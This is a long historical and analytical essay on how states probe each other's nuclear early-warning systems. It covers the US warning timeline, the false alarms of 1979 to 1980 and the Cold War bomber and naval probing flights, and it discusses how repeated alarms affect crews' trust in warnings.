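# Peacetime probing of nuclear warning systems and the risk of misread attacks

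## Warning systems, probes and the two ways a probe can do harm

A nuclear warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers, staff and procedures that a state uses to detect a possible missile attack and judge whether it is real. The United States and the Soviet Union built large warning systems during the Cold War, and China is now building one. A state probes a rival's system by deliberately provoking it, for instance by flying a bomber toward the rival's border, and watching which sensors respond, how fast they respond and what the rival's forces do next. This information is useful to military planners, but the staff who run the rival's system see only signals and have minutes to decide what they mean. They may mistake a probe for an attack, or they may see so many harmless alarms that they doubt a true one.

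### From satellite to president

The basic design of the American system is decades old. In their inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described a two-step process. An infrared satellite first detects the heat of a burning missile motor, and software compares the heat pattern with those recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, a fault or natural glare that causes a false reading in one sensor will probably not cause one in the other.

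In 1980, duty officers at four command posts received the results. The most important post was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters. If anything looked odd, the officers held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had convened one up to October 1980.

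*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the modern sequence for a Russian intercontinental missile. Bruce Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to warning crews |
| 4 | Crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
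| 4 to 9 | On medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | A senior officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses; the Pentagon war room checks his identity and sends the order |
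| 20 to 22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The warning crews thus have three minutes between the first data and their report. Blair (2020) estimates in *Loose cannons* that the president has roughly six minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Both are reconstructions by outside experts, and accounts differ even on who speaks to the president. In Blair's later version, a duty officer at the Pentagon gives the main briefing, while in the Congressional Research Service's account (2024), the head of US Strategic Command explains the options.

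The president's briefing starts at about the ninth minute, but the radars confirm the attack only between the tenth and the fifteenth, so the first briefing relies on satellite data alone. Radar data, the main protection against a false reading, arrive while the president is already deliberating.

Missiles fired from submarines leave less time for warning. Blair puts their flight time at 10 to 15 minutes, and he thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched near the coast might give no warning. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, judged that an attack on the national leadership would leave the least time for a decision.

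### Why the minutes matter

A president who meant to wait for explosions before responding could ignore most of this timetable. The time pressure comes from launch under attack, the option of firing nuclear forces after warning of an attack but before its warheads destroy them. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) date the American posture to 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet strike could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos along with the command posts that controlled them. Working backwards from impact, the planners allotted five minutes to the launch sequence, which left 25 for detection, assessment, communication and decision. RAND had estimated in a 1975 report (in National Security Archive, 2019) that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

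The option was technically practical before it became policy. Early radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to another National Security Archive collection, and the satellites of the early 1970s added more. Blair dates a comparable Soviet capability to the early 1980s. China has moved the same way. Defence24's *Launch on warning* describes a Chinese concept of "early warning counterstrike" that relies on at least three satellites and seven large radars, a network so thin that losing one satellite could blind it.

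Analysts disagree about whether the United States needs the option to launch on warning. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike, which weakens the original reason for launching quickly. Blair worries more about the command system, which he thinks a few dozen warheads could paralyse, but he still regards launch on warning as too dangerous to keep. James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, argues in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) for keeping the option but also letting presidents order a response that begins some hours later, which they could cancel if the attack turned out not to be real.

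US employment guidance, quoted in a War on the Rocks essay, has required the military to "retain the option of launching those forces promptly". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning revisions to its guidance in August 2026, so any description of current policy may soon be out of date.

### Two errors and one threshold

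A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm, which is a report of an attack when there is none, or by missing a real attack, either because the system doesn't report it or because its staff dismiss the report. The alarm threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system or its staff raise an alarm. For a given set of sensors, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing an attack, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

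A simple model makes the trade exact. Suppose that software condenses all the evidence about an event into one score. Harmless events score 0 on average, real attacks score *d* on average, and both kinds vary around their average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The system raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Then

probability of a false alarm, per harmless event = 1 − Φ(*t*)

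probability of a missed attack, per real attack = Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *d* = 3. A threshold of 1 gives a false alarm for 15.9 percent of harmless events and misses 2.3 percent of attacks. Raise the threshold to 2 and the two figures change places. Only better evidence improves both at once: with *d* = 4 and a threshold of 2, each error falls to 2.3 percent. A second, independent sensor such as the radar has this effect, which is why its late arrival in the timetable is costly.

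The numbers in this example are invented, and real systems need far lower rates because harmless events are so common. Space Systems Command, the branch of the US Space Force that buys its satellites, counts more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A "false alarm" here is a sensor track that no missile caused, and very few such tracks become a report of attack. If 2.3 percent of the 6,500 events produced a report of attack, staff would receive about 150 such reports a month.

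A series of thresholds filters the events. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Officers called another 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. Only four events went on to a threat assessment conference. The senators called the balance between missing a launch and overloading the staff with irrelevant data "a continuing problem". Better hardware does not remove it. A manager at the arms maker Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

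Machine-learning warning models now do part of the filtering. These programs use sensor data to estimate whether a missile launch or an attack is under way. Engineers train a model on recorded or simulated readings with known causes, and the model then assigns each new reading a label or a score. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Northrop's version, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

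Such a model has an alarm threshold like any other part of the chain. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports an 80% reduction in false tracks for a set of US infrared satellites. That figure measures only one kind of error, and the filter's usefulness also depends on how many real launches it would discard. Evidence on that is hard to get. Falcone and colleagues note that missile launches are too rare to supply enough training data, so developers must fill the gap with simulations based on intelligence about rival missiles, and then have few real events to check the result against. The Pentagon still wants to go further. In September 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts with a confidence score within five seconds of receiving the data, according to Military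 Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

A warning error becomes a catastrophe only through the president's decision about whether to launch. Winnefeld sets out four cases. If there is no attack and the president does not launch, the result is a close call. If the attack is real and the president launches, deterrence has failed but the response is the intended one. The other two cases are the disasters Winnefeld wants to prevent: the president leaves a real attack unanswered because of uncertainty, or orders an irrevocable launch in response to an attack that never happened.

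### Probes, incidental stimuli and tests

Writers on nuclear risk often group together three kinds of event that have different causes.

- **A probe** is an action that a state takes to provoke a rival's warning system and learn from its reaction. In the early 1980s American aircraft flew toward Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, partly to see how Soviet radars and air defences responded.
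- **An incidental stimulus** is an exercise, missile test or scientific launch that sets off a warning system though that was not its purpose. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its crews. American computers projected an unusual danger area for one of them, and officers convened a threat assessment conference.
- **An operators' test** is a trial that the system's own staff run. On 6 June 1980 NORAD tried to reproduce a computer fault that had shown phantom missiles three days earlier. It succeeded, and bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

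Incidental stimuli are by far the most common of the three in the public record. In a talk that the Abolition Forum summarised, Blair listed Japanese satellite launches, Iranian and Chinese missile tests, Hamas rockets and wildfires in the American Southwest among the events that warning crews must assess.

A sensor cannot tell a training launch from a probe, because a missile makes the same plume whether it is fired for practice or to provoke a reaction. Operators can schedule their own tests and isolate them from live displays, and NORAD opened a separate facility for this purpose after June 1980. A state can also announce a training launch in advance, but it has a motive to keep a probe secret, because a forewarned rival would not react as it would to a surprise. A navy may record the other side's radar emissions during a genuine exercise, and historians then need documents rather than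 sensor logs to determine which purpose came first.

The two best-known scares of this kind were not probes. NATO held the Able Archer exercise of November 1983 to rehearse its own command procedures, and scientists launched the Norwegian rocket of January 1995 to study the northern lights. Both are still some evidence of how staff and leaders handle an ambiguous signal, because those receiving it had to judge what they saw without knowing the sender's purpose. They are poor evidence of how often states probe or what a probing state learns, and a single episode cannot show how repeated alarms over several years affect trust.

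### Two hazards

A probe works by resembling the start of an attack. If it looked harmless, the rival's system would not react and the probing state would learn little. The more informative the probe, the more likely someone is to mistake it for an attack. The mistake can happen within minutes, when warning crews judge a track on a screen, or over weeks, when intelligence officers collect signs that a rival is preparing for war. The Soviet programme RYAN, begun in 1981, collected such signs to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike.

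The slower misreading can do as much damage as the fast one. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side sees an advantage in striking first, and Blair describes fear of the other side's first strike as the leading textbook cause of instability. A government that mistakes a probe for preparation for an attack comes to fear a first strike, and its precautions may then alarm its rival. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Such steps protect forces from attack, but they also look like the start of one. Blair observes that rivals intensify reconnaissance at the start of a crisis, which adds to the danger because leaders then already expect an attack and are most inclined to believe an alarm.

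Repeated alarms create the opposite hazard, because each one that proves harmless gives staff a reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Commanders may also formally raise the threshold for acting, as the US Air Force did in 1980. Before June of that year, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The change was sensible, since the phantom missiles had appeared only in NORAD's messages. But a false alarm had led the command to demand more evidence before acting, and a rival able to cause alarms at will could try to produce the same effect.

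Senators Hart and Goldwater saw the difficulty while investigating false data that came from a faulty chip, not an adversary. Controllers had recognised the error within minutes, but some confusion followed while they looked for its source. The senators asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack preceded by stray data, but had no answer.

Blair says that in the two most frightening false alarms the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the prescribed three, and that their superiors dismissed them immediately. A crew that knows this has another reason to settle a doubtful case quickly. Whether it treats the warning as real or false will depend partly on what recent alarms turned out to be, and a rival's frequent probes become part of that record.

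## Border flights, missile tests and false alarms, 1950s to 1980

American aircraft were provoking Soviet defences years before either country could detect a missile launch from space. *Maybe You Had to Be There*, the Department of Defense's history of the reconnaissance effort, describes the American intelligence map of the Soviet Union in 1945 as a blank sheet of paper. Aircrews helped fill it in by photographing bases and recording radar signals, so that bombers could find a way through the defences if war came.

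Moscow treated the flights as hostile. Flights along the border were legal, but Soviet forces shot down many of the aircraft, most of them over international waters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early Overflights*. The article calls flying over Soviet territory essentially an act of war. The Soviet Union had particular reason to be sensitive, because German aircraft had made similar flights just before Germany invaded in June 1941, to prepare for the attack.

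President Eisenhower made the final decision on each military overflight himself until he ended the programme in December 1956, according to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. In *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, the historian Maloney (2026) describes one series of flights as sustained probing of Soviet air defences. From March to May 1956, pairs of RB-47s, the reconnaissance version of the B-47 bomber, flew against the Soviet Arctic, and then six of them crossed eastern Siberia together, which a radar operator could not have told from six bombers on their way to a target.

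American flights along the Arctic coast became routine. *The Missiles of Anadyr* (Maloney, 2016) counts eight RB-47 sorties a month. The flights stopped after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and President Kennedy resumed them in February 1961. Soviet bombers made similar flights. Two of them flew along the coast of Alaska in March 1958. More followed, but American fighters did not manage to intercept any until December 1961.

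A misreading in those years could have had grave results. In July 1962, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet strategy favoured striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. Soviet agents in the American armed forces also had orders to report any change in alert level.

### The B-47s over the Arctic, 1956

In autumn 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. On 5 November, Moscow sent London and Paris letters that hinted at rocket attacks. Two weeks later, American listening posts intercepted Soviet tracking reports on more than 20 aircraft, probably bombers, flying from Moscow toward the North Pole. The reports stopped once the aircraft had passed the 80th parallel. American analysts had seen single bombers that far north before, but never a large group.

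Seventy-two American B-47s took off on 29 November in Operation ROAD BLOCK. Maloney has reconstructed the route of one of the two wings that took part. Its aircraft refuelled over the Atlantic and again near Greenland, flew northwest toward the Arctic Circle, split into groups of four and turned southwest across Canada to practise bomb runs on targets in the United States. Soviet observers would have seen a long line of bombers heading toward the Pole and then turning away. About half of the 72 aircraft carried nuclear bombs. Maloney concludes that the thermonuclear bombs had no cores and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, but Soviet observers could not have known that.

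Maloney interprets the operation as a signal of American strength rather than a probe. A government sends a signal for its rival to notice and understand, and a probe to observe how the rival reacts. Strategic Air Command (SAC) was also flying smaller reconnaissance missions at the time, with five RB-47s operating from Greenland, and these were closer to probes.

Maloney's evidence that ROAD BLOCK was a signal is circumstantial. On 8 November, eleven days before the Soviet Arctic flights that supposedly prompted ROAD BLOCK, the US Air Force asked for permission to cross Canadian airspace and already gave 29 and 30 November as the planned dates. The operation was also useful as training, because B-47 crews rarely flew with the weight of a real bomb. The mass loading of weapons exposed weaknesses that the Air Force corrected in 1957. No available document ties Eisenhower to the decision, although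 Maloney finds it hard to believe that the president did not know.

Moscow's reaction is even harder to establish. Maloney found nothing about the operation in the memoirs of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev or his son. He infers that the Soviet leadership understood the message, because it made no further bomber demonstrations until late February 1957 and kept its airborne troops in Ukraine. But Britain and France announced their withdrawal from Suez in the same weeks, which would have eased the crisis anyway. The files do show that American officials thought the Soviet side might notice, since State Department staff discussed "the possibility of reactions on their part" before the bombers left.

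Maloney's best guess is that Moscow sent the flight of 19–20 November to test how far Eisenhower would go. If he is right, it tested American resolve more than American radars. Earlier, on 25 August, Eisenhower had suspended all border reconnaissance flights to avoid an incident as the Suez dispute worsened. Six days later he let them gradually resume.

### Early missile warning and the Cuban crisis

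Missile-warning radars introduced a new source of error. In October 1960, one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Staff quickly realized the report was false.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American U-2 strayed over Soviet territory on 27 October, and the United States went ahead with missile tests from California. The flight was an accident and any effect of the tests on Soviet warning systems was incidental, so neither was a probe. But Moscow had already protested after a U-2 flew over Sakhalin Island on 30 August.

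The accident also happened while SAC was using B-52 bombers on airborne alert to impress Khrushchev. Maloney notes that their number could rise from 12 to as many as 65 as a crisis developed. A Soviet officer thus had to distinguish a lost aircraft and a scheduled test from real preparations for war. The National Security Archive notes that the crisis also produced several false warnings on the American side, some involving NORAD, and that they remained almost unknown for many years.

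### How often the alarms came

The record is much fuller from 1979, because the alarms of that year and the next led to a Senate inquiry. Hart and Goldwater's figures show how many events the staff had to judge.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
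| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about 129 to about 360 a month, and conferences on possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month. The senators did not explain the increase. Part of it may be unrelated to missiles, since officers also held routine conferences when they moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that could produce odd readings.

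The figures for equipment faults are much less reliable. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device transmitted false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. False data entered the system on at least five days between 5 March and 6 June 1980, counting test data that escaped into live channels.

A piece of space debris, a simulated attack, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip each triggered one of the four threat assessment conferences. None of these was a probe, but they are relevant here because each presented the same staff with a signal that might have meant war.

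### Space debris and a simulated attack, autumn 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning sensor had indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes remaining, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

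A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon that watched for submarine-launched missiles picked up a spent rocket body in a low orbit that was about to decay, and the system generated a false launch point and a false point of impact. According to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, the radar unit had mistaken a space object for a missile. Hart and Goldwater give the cause but do not record how long the alarm lasted or whether any forces moved.

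The alarm of 9 November looked far worse, with screens at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the reserve Pentagon command post showing a mass attack. A later National Security Archive summary puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post took off without him. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), missile crews went to a higher state of alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft.

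Staff checked the sensors to determine whether the attack was real. Wright says NORAD contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says satellite data did not confirm the attack and leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes. According to the National Security Archive's summary, NORAD reached its conclusion after eight minutes. Both times are longer than the three minutes that crews now have.

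According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the live warning display. This account corrects early press reports, repeated by Wright, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

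The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. In a memoir, the former White House staff member Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The 2012 collection places the call on 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and was caused by a chip that replaced zeros with twos, which could easily turn an empty field into 2,200. The November display showed 1,400.

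Newspapers reported the November alarm within days, and on 14 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told senior American leaders at the time. The United States replied through a State Department official on 4 December, calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that US forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural".

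It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert before the press reported it. If it did, Soviet officers would have seen fighters and a command aircraft take off with no visible cause. After the next alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The two governments had signed a protocol on emergency messages in 1976, but their exchange of notes in 1979 took three weeks, too slow to help during an alarm.

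### Test data and a Soviet training launch, March 1980

Test data reached the live system again on two successive days in March 1980. According to memos collected in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), engineers were testing a new West Coast radar on 5 March that was not yet in service. After completing two simulations without trouble, they started a third at 19:44 Greenwich time, and the radar's computer matched one simulated target to a real one. NORAD called a missile display conference a minute later, and its staff recognised the error at once.

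The next day's test involved a warning satellite. The organisers had told everyone concerned 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone line open among the participants. At 19:00 an operator at the satellite's ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the station sent test data as real. NORAD called a display conference at 19:04, but the participants had already recognised the mistake. In their memos, the Joint Chiefs attributed the error to the Australian operator, while the Pentagon's research chief wrote that a US station had given the wrong instruction. No forces moved on either day.

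On 14 March, a week later, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November error. The safeguards had given staff advance notice, which let them dismiss the test data quickly, but had not kept the data out of live channels.

That same evening the system detected real missiles from the Soviet training launch near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Such launches were not unusual, but this time the computers drew a "fan", the area in which a missile might land, that covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 21:30 Washington time. At 21:32 officers convened the threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Odom joined the call within a minute and reported the events to Brzezinski the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*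 (1980).

The conference ended five minutes later, when staff established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater count four. They also date the launch to 15 March, probably because it was already the 15th in Greenwich time. Odom thought officers might have avoided the conference, but what he heard on the line convinced him that calling it was prudent.

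Of all the American alarms of these two years, this one comes closest to showing what a probe with missiles would do. The Soviet Union had launched real missiles, and the American staff had to judge them from a projected track. SAC changed its readiness before the conference began, and the command aircraft moved when the conference started. Moscow had no known wish to provoke a reaction, but if Soviet observers were able to see those changes, they learned something about the American response.

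The launch also shows how much a crew depends on the early part of a missile's flight. A fan is wide at first because the computer has little data, and the fan narrows as more data arrive. A rival could fire a missile on a track that threatened North America for the first few minutes but ended harmlessly in Soviet territory. NORAD's staff would have had no reason to dismiss it until the projected impact moved away from American soil. This could have mattered at a threat assessment conference because, under a White House notification chart published by the National Security Archive, a medium or high assessment by NORAD immediately turned the call into a missile attack conference.

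### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

A minor false alert on 28 May 1980 later looked like a forerunner of the June alarms. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles flying toward the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped, in one account to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing. The SAC duty controller nevertheless ordered crews to their aircraft. When the display cleared, he told them to shut down their engines but stay on board.

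SAC's display then showed land-based Soviet missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference. The command posts already believed that the data were false, but he wanted to end the incident by making sure everybody knew there was no threat. The threat assessment conference automatically triggered preparations to launch command aircraft. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

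Hart and Goldwater list three clues that had persuaded the staff that the alarm was false. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different information. SAC and the Pentagon could partly check the first clue themselves, because the satellites and the newest submarine-missile radars sent data directly to all four main command posts. Data from the radars that tracked land-based missiles went only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD for it.

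The fault was in the equipment NORAD used to send messages. NORAD constantly transmitted a filler message to check that the lines worked. This message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random for different command posts. NORAD's officers could not see what their equipment was sending.

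At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, SAC and the Pentagon again received reports of land-based missiles, and SAC again sent crews to their aircraft. Staff judged the data false within minutes, though more phantom launches appeared while they searched for the cause. Officers did not call a threat assessment conference this time, and the president's command aircraft stayed where it was, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day. NORAD then switched to its backup computer.

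Engineers eventually blamed the chip after several laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive suggests that the test of 6 June reproduced the fault and later ones did not. The design fault was easier to establish than the broken part, and NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer contained a count of missiles. It also added a check for altered messages and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

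Officials now approved the separate test computer that NORAD had failed to get before November 1979. Approval took under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the computer began limited work on 29 September 1980.

### How staff recognised the errors

The staff had to decide whether an attack was under way long before they could find out what had gone wrong. In November 1979 they took six to eight minutes to decide, but NORAD never found out exactly how the simulated data had entered the warning system. In June 1980 the decision again took minutes, and the search for the cause took days. A crew has to decide whether to dismiss an alarm before it can be explained, using whatever other evidence is at hand.

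How staff could recognize a false alarm depended on the source of the signal. If a computer or message fault produced phantom missiles, they could check the sensors, which would show no launch. They dismissed the test data of March 1980 even faster because they knew a test was in progress. In November 1979 they did not know that a simulation was running, and it looked much more like a plausible attack than the random twos of June 1980.

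When a rival launches a real missile, the easiest check, comparing one sensor with another, cannot show whether it is an attack. Sensors correctly detected the Kuril missiles, and a second sensor could only have confirmed that they existed. Staff had to wait until the track showed where the missiles would land. They would have to do the same if a rival used a missile as a probe, and they would lack the advance notice that helped them with their own side's tests.

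Officials drew reassurance from these episodes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. According to Time, Brown, who trusted the people reading the data, told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead "from time to time", but that there was no chance of an irretrievable action.

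The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that this confidence is justified. He argues that the same faults could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the design of the system. The Kuril launches and the June alarms were less than three months apart. If they had happened on the same night, SAC's controllers would have seen real missiles on the sensors and false ones on the display from NORAD, and would have lost the clue that counted most in June. Luck therefore played some part, although the staff had two other clues in June and used them.

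### Early evidence on trust

On 16 November 1979, a week after the simulated attack, Marshall Shulman, who advised Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on Soviet policy, wrote Vance a memo about false alerts. He said that they were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He thought Washington could hardly blame Moscow for being worried, and he considered the proposed reply to Brezhnev childish. Somebody drew a line through the memo, so it is uncertain whether Vance saw it.

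Shulman was a diplomat who had no part in running the warning system, so his remark is weak evidence about the crews. But it fits what defence officials said at the time. According to a press summary in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), they told reporters that staff had taken the November alert "skeptically" and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of error almost from the start.

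Wright thinks low tension between the two countries helped the staff to doubt the November warning, and they were right to doubt it. But a real surprise attack might also begin at a quiet time. The accounts do not show whether the staff were sceptical because of what the display showed or because they had come to expect false alarms. Officials also had a reason to exaggerate their early doubts, which made the episode look less frightening.

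The forces' behaviour is also ambiguous. NORAD launched fighters in November but not in June, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that it had learned something. It may have learned to check the sensors first, or that an alarm is usually false. SAC sent crews to their bombers on 3 June and again on 6 June, even though its officers had seen the same fault produce the same kind of display three days earlier.

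Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but that the failures no longer triggered alert measures. Either better checks or growing indifference among the staff could explain this. Counting alerts cannot show which, because the two explanations differ only in how the staff would treat a real attack, and no attack occurred.

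## American air and naval probes of Soviet warning, 1981 to 1983

Within weeks of Ronald Reagan's inauguration, American aircraft began flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment. CIA historian Ben Fischer dates the first flights to mid-February 1981. These flights were deliberate provocations, unlike the causes of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997) quotes two officials on how the flights worked. General Jack Chain, a former head of Strategic Air Command, said bombers sometimes flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars "would click on", while at other times fighter-bombers approached the Soviet Union's Asian or European edge. At the busiest times there were several flights a week, at irregular intervals. The flights then stopped and began again a few weeks later. William Schneider, a former State Department official,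 had read secret reports written after the flights. He said a squadron would fly toward the border, radars would light up and units would go on alert, and then the squadron would turn back.

Chain said the irregular timing made the flights more unsettling. It probably also made them more informative, because radar crews could not prepare for them.

Turning back also kept the pilots within a limit that the United States had set for itself in 1970, when it stopped flying into foreign airspace to provoke air defences. It did so after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane and a Pentagon study found that the risks of such flights outweighed their benefits.

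### What the flights were for

The first flights were meant to deter Moscow from using Soviet troops, then exercising along the Polish border, against Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. But in *Threat Perception, Scare Tactic, or False Alarm?*, an article that the CIA originally classified as secret, Fischer argues that the programme as a whole served more to keep Soviet leaders uncertain than to signal American intentions. Fischer adds that the White House believed Moscow saw Reagan as a reckless "cowboy" and hoped to exploit that image. The flights also searched for gaps in the Soviet warning system.

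A history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, describes American warships launching aircraft that flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back late, forcing Soviet fighters to take off. According to the history, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2018).

These aims conflicted because deterrence over Poland required Soviet leaders to understand what would and would not bring an American response, while unsettling them required keeping them unsure. The search for gaps also worked best if radar crews reacted as they would to a real attack. A flight that frightened Moscow could therefore be a useful probe without making clear how the United States would respond to Soviet action in Poland.

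Most of what is known about the flights comes from interviews in Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994), which first revealed the programme. Fred Iklé, a former undersecretary of defense, told Schweizer that "nothing was written down about it, so there would be no paper trail." Yet Schneider said he had read reports on the flights. Iklé may have meant that nobody recorded the decision to fly, but the two statements are hard to fully reconcile.

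Fischer notes that few people have challenged the descriptions in Schweizer's book, although many dispute its larger claim that a secret American offensive brought down the Soviet Union. The lack of challenge is weak evidence for the descriptions, because only a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon knew about the programme. The National Security Agency's history is stronger evidence, but it describes aircraft launched from ships, not bombers crossing the Pole. The recollections that Fischer quotes give neither the total number of flights nor their distances from the border, so they cannot show whether Soviet reactions grew stronger or weaker with repetition.

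### The North Atlantic exercise of 1981

In March 1981 Reagan authorised the Navy to exercise near the sea approaches to the Soviet Union, in places where American warships had rarely or never gone. That August and September, 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the carrier *Eisenhower*, passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain undetected by the Soviet Union. The crews kept radio silence, restricted their radar emissions, jammed Soviet radars and transmitted false radar signals. The Soviet Union launched a radar satellite into low orbit to look for the fleet, but the fleet evaded it too.

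When the ships came within reach of Soviet long-range reconnaissance aircraft, the Soviet crews could identify them but not track them. Navy fighters then simulated an attack on the Soviet planes while they were refuelling in the air. The fighters flew low to stay below shore radar coverage and started from about 1,600 kilometres away, roughly twice the range most experts expected of carrier aircraft. Later a cruiser and three other ships left the main force, sailed round the north of Norway into the Barents Sea and spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, an important Soviet military area.

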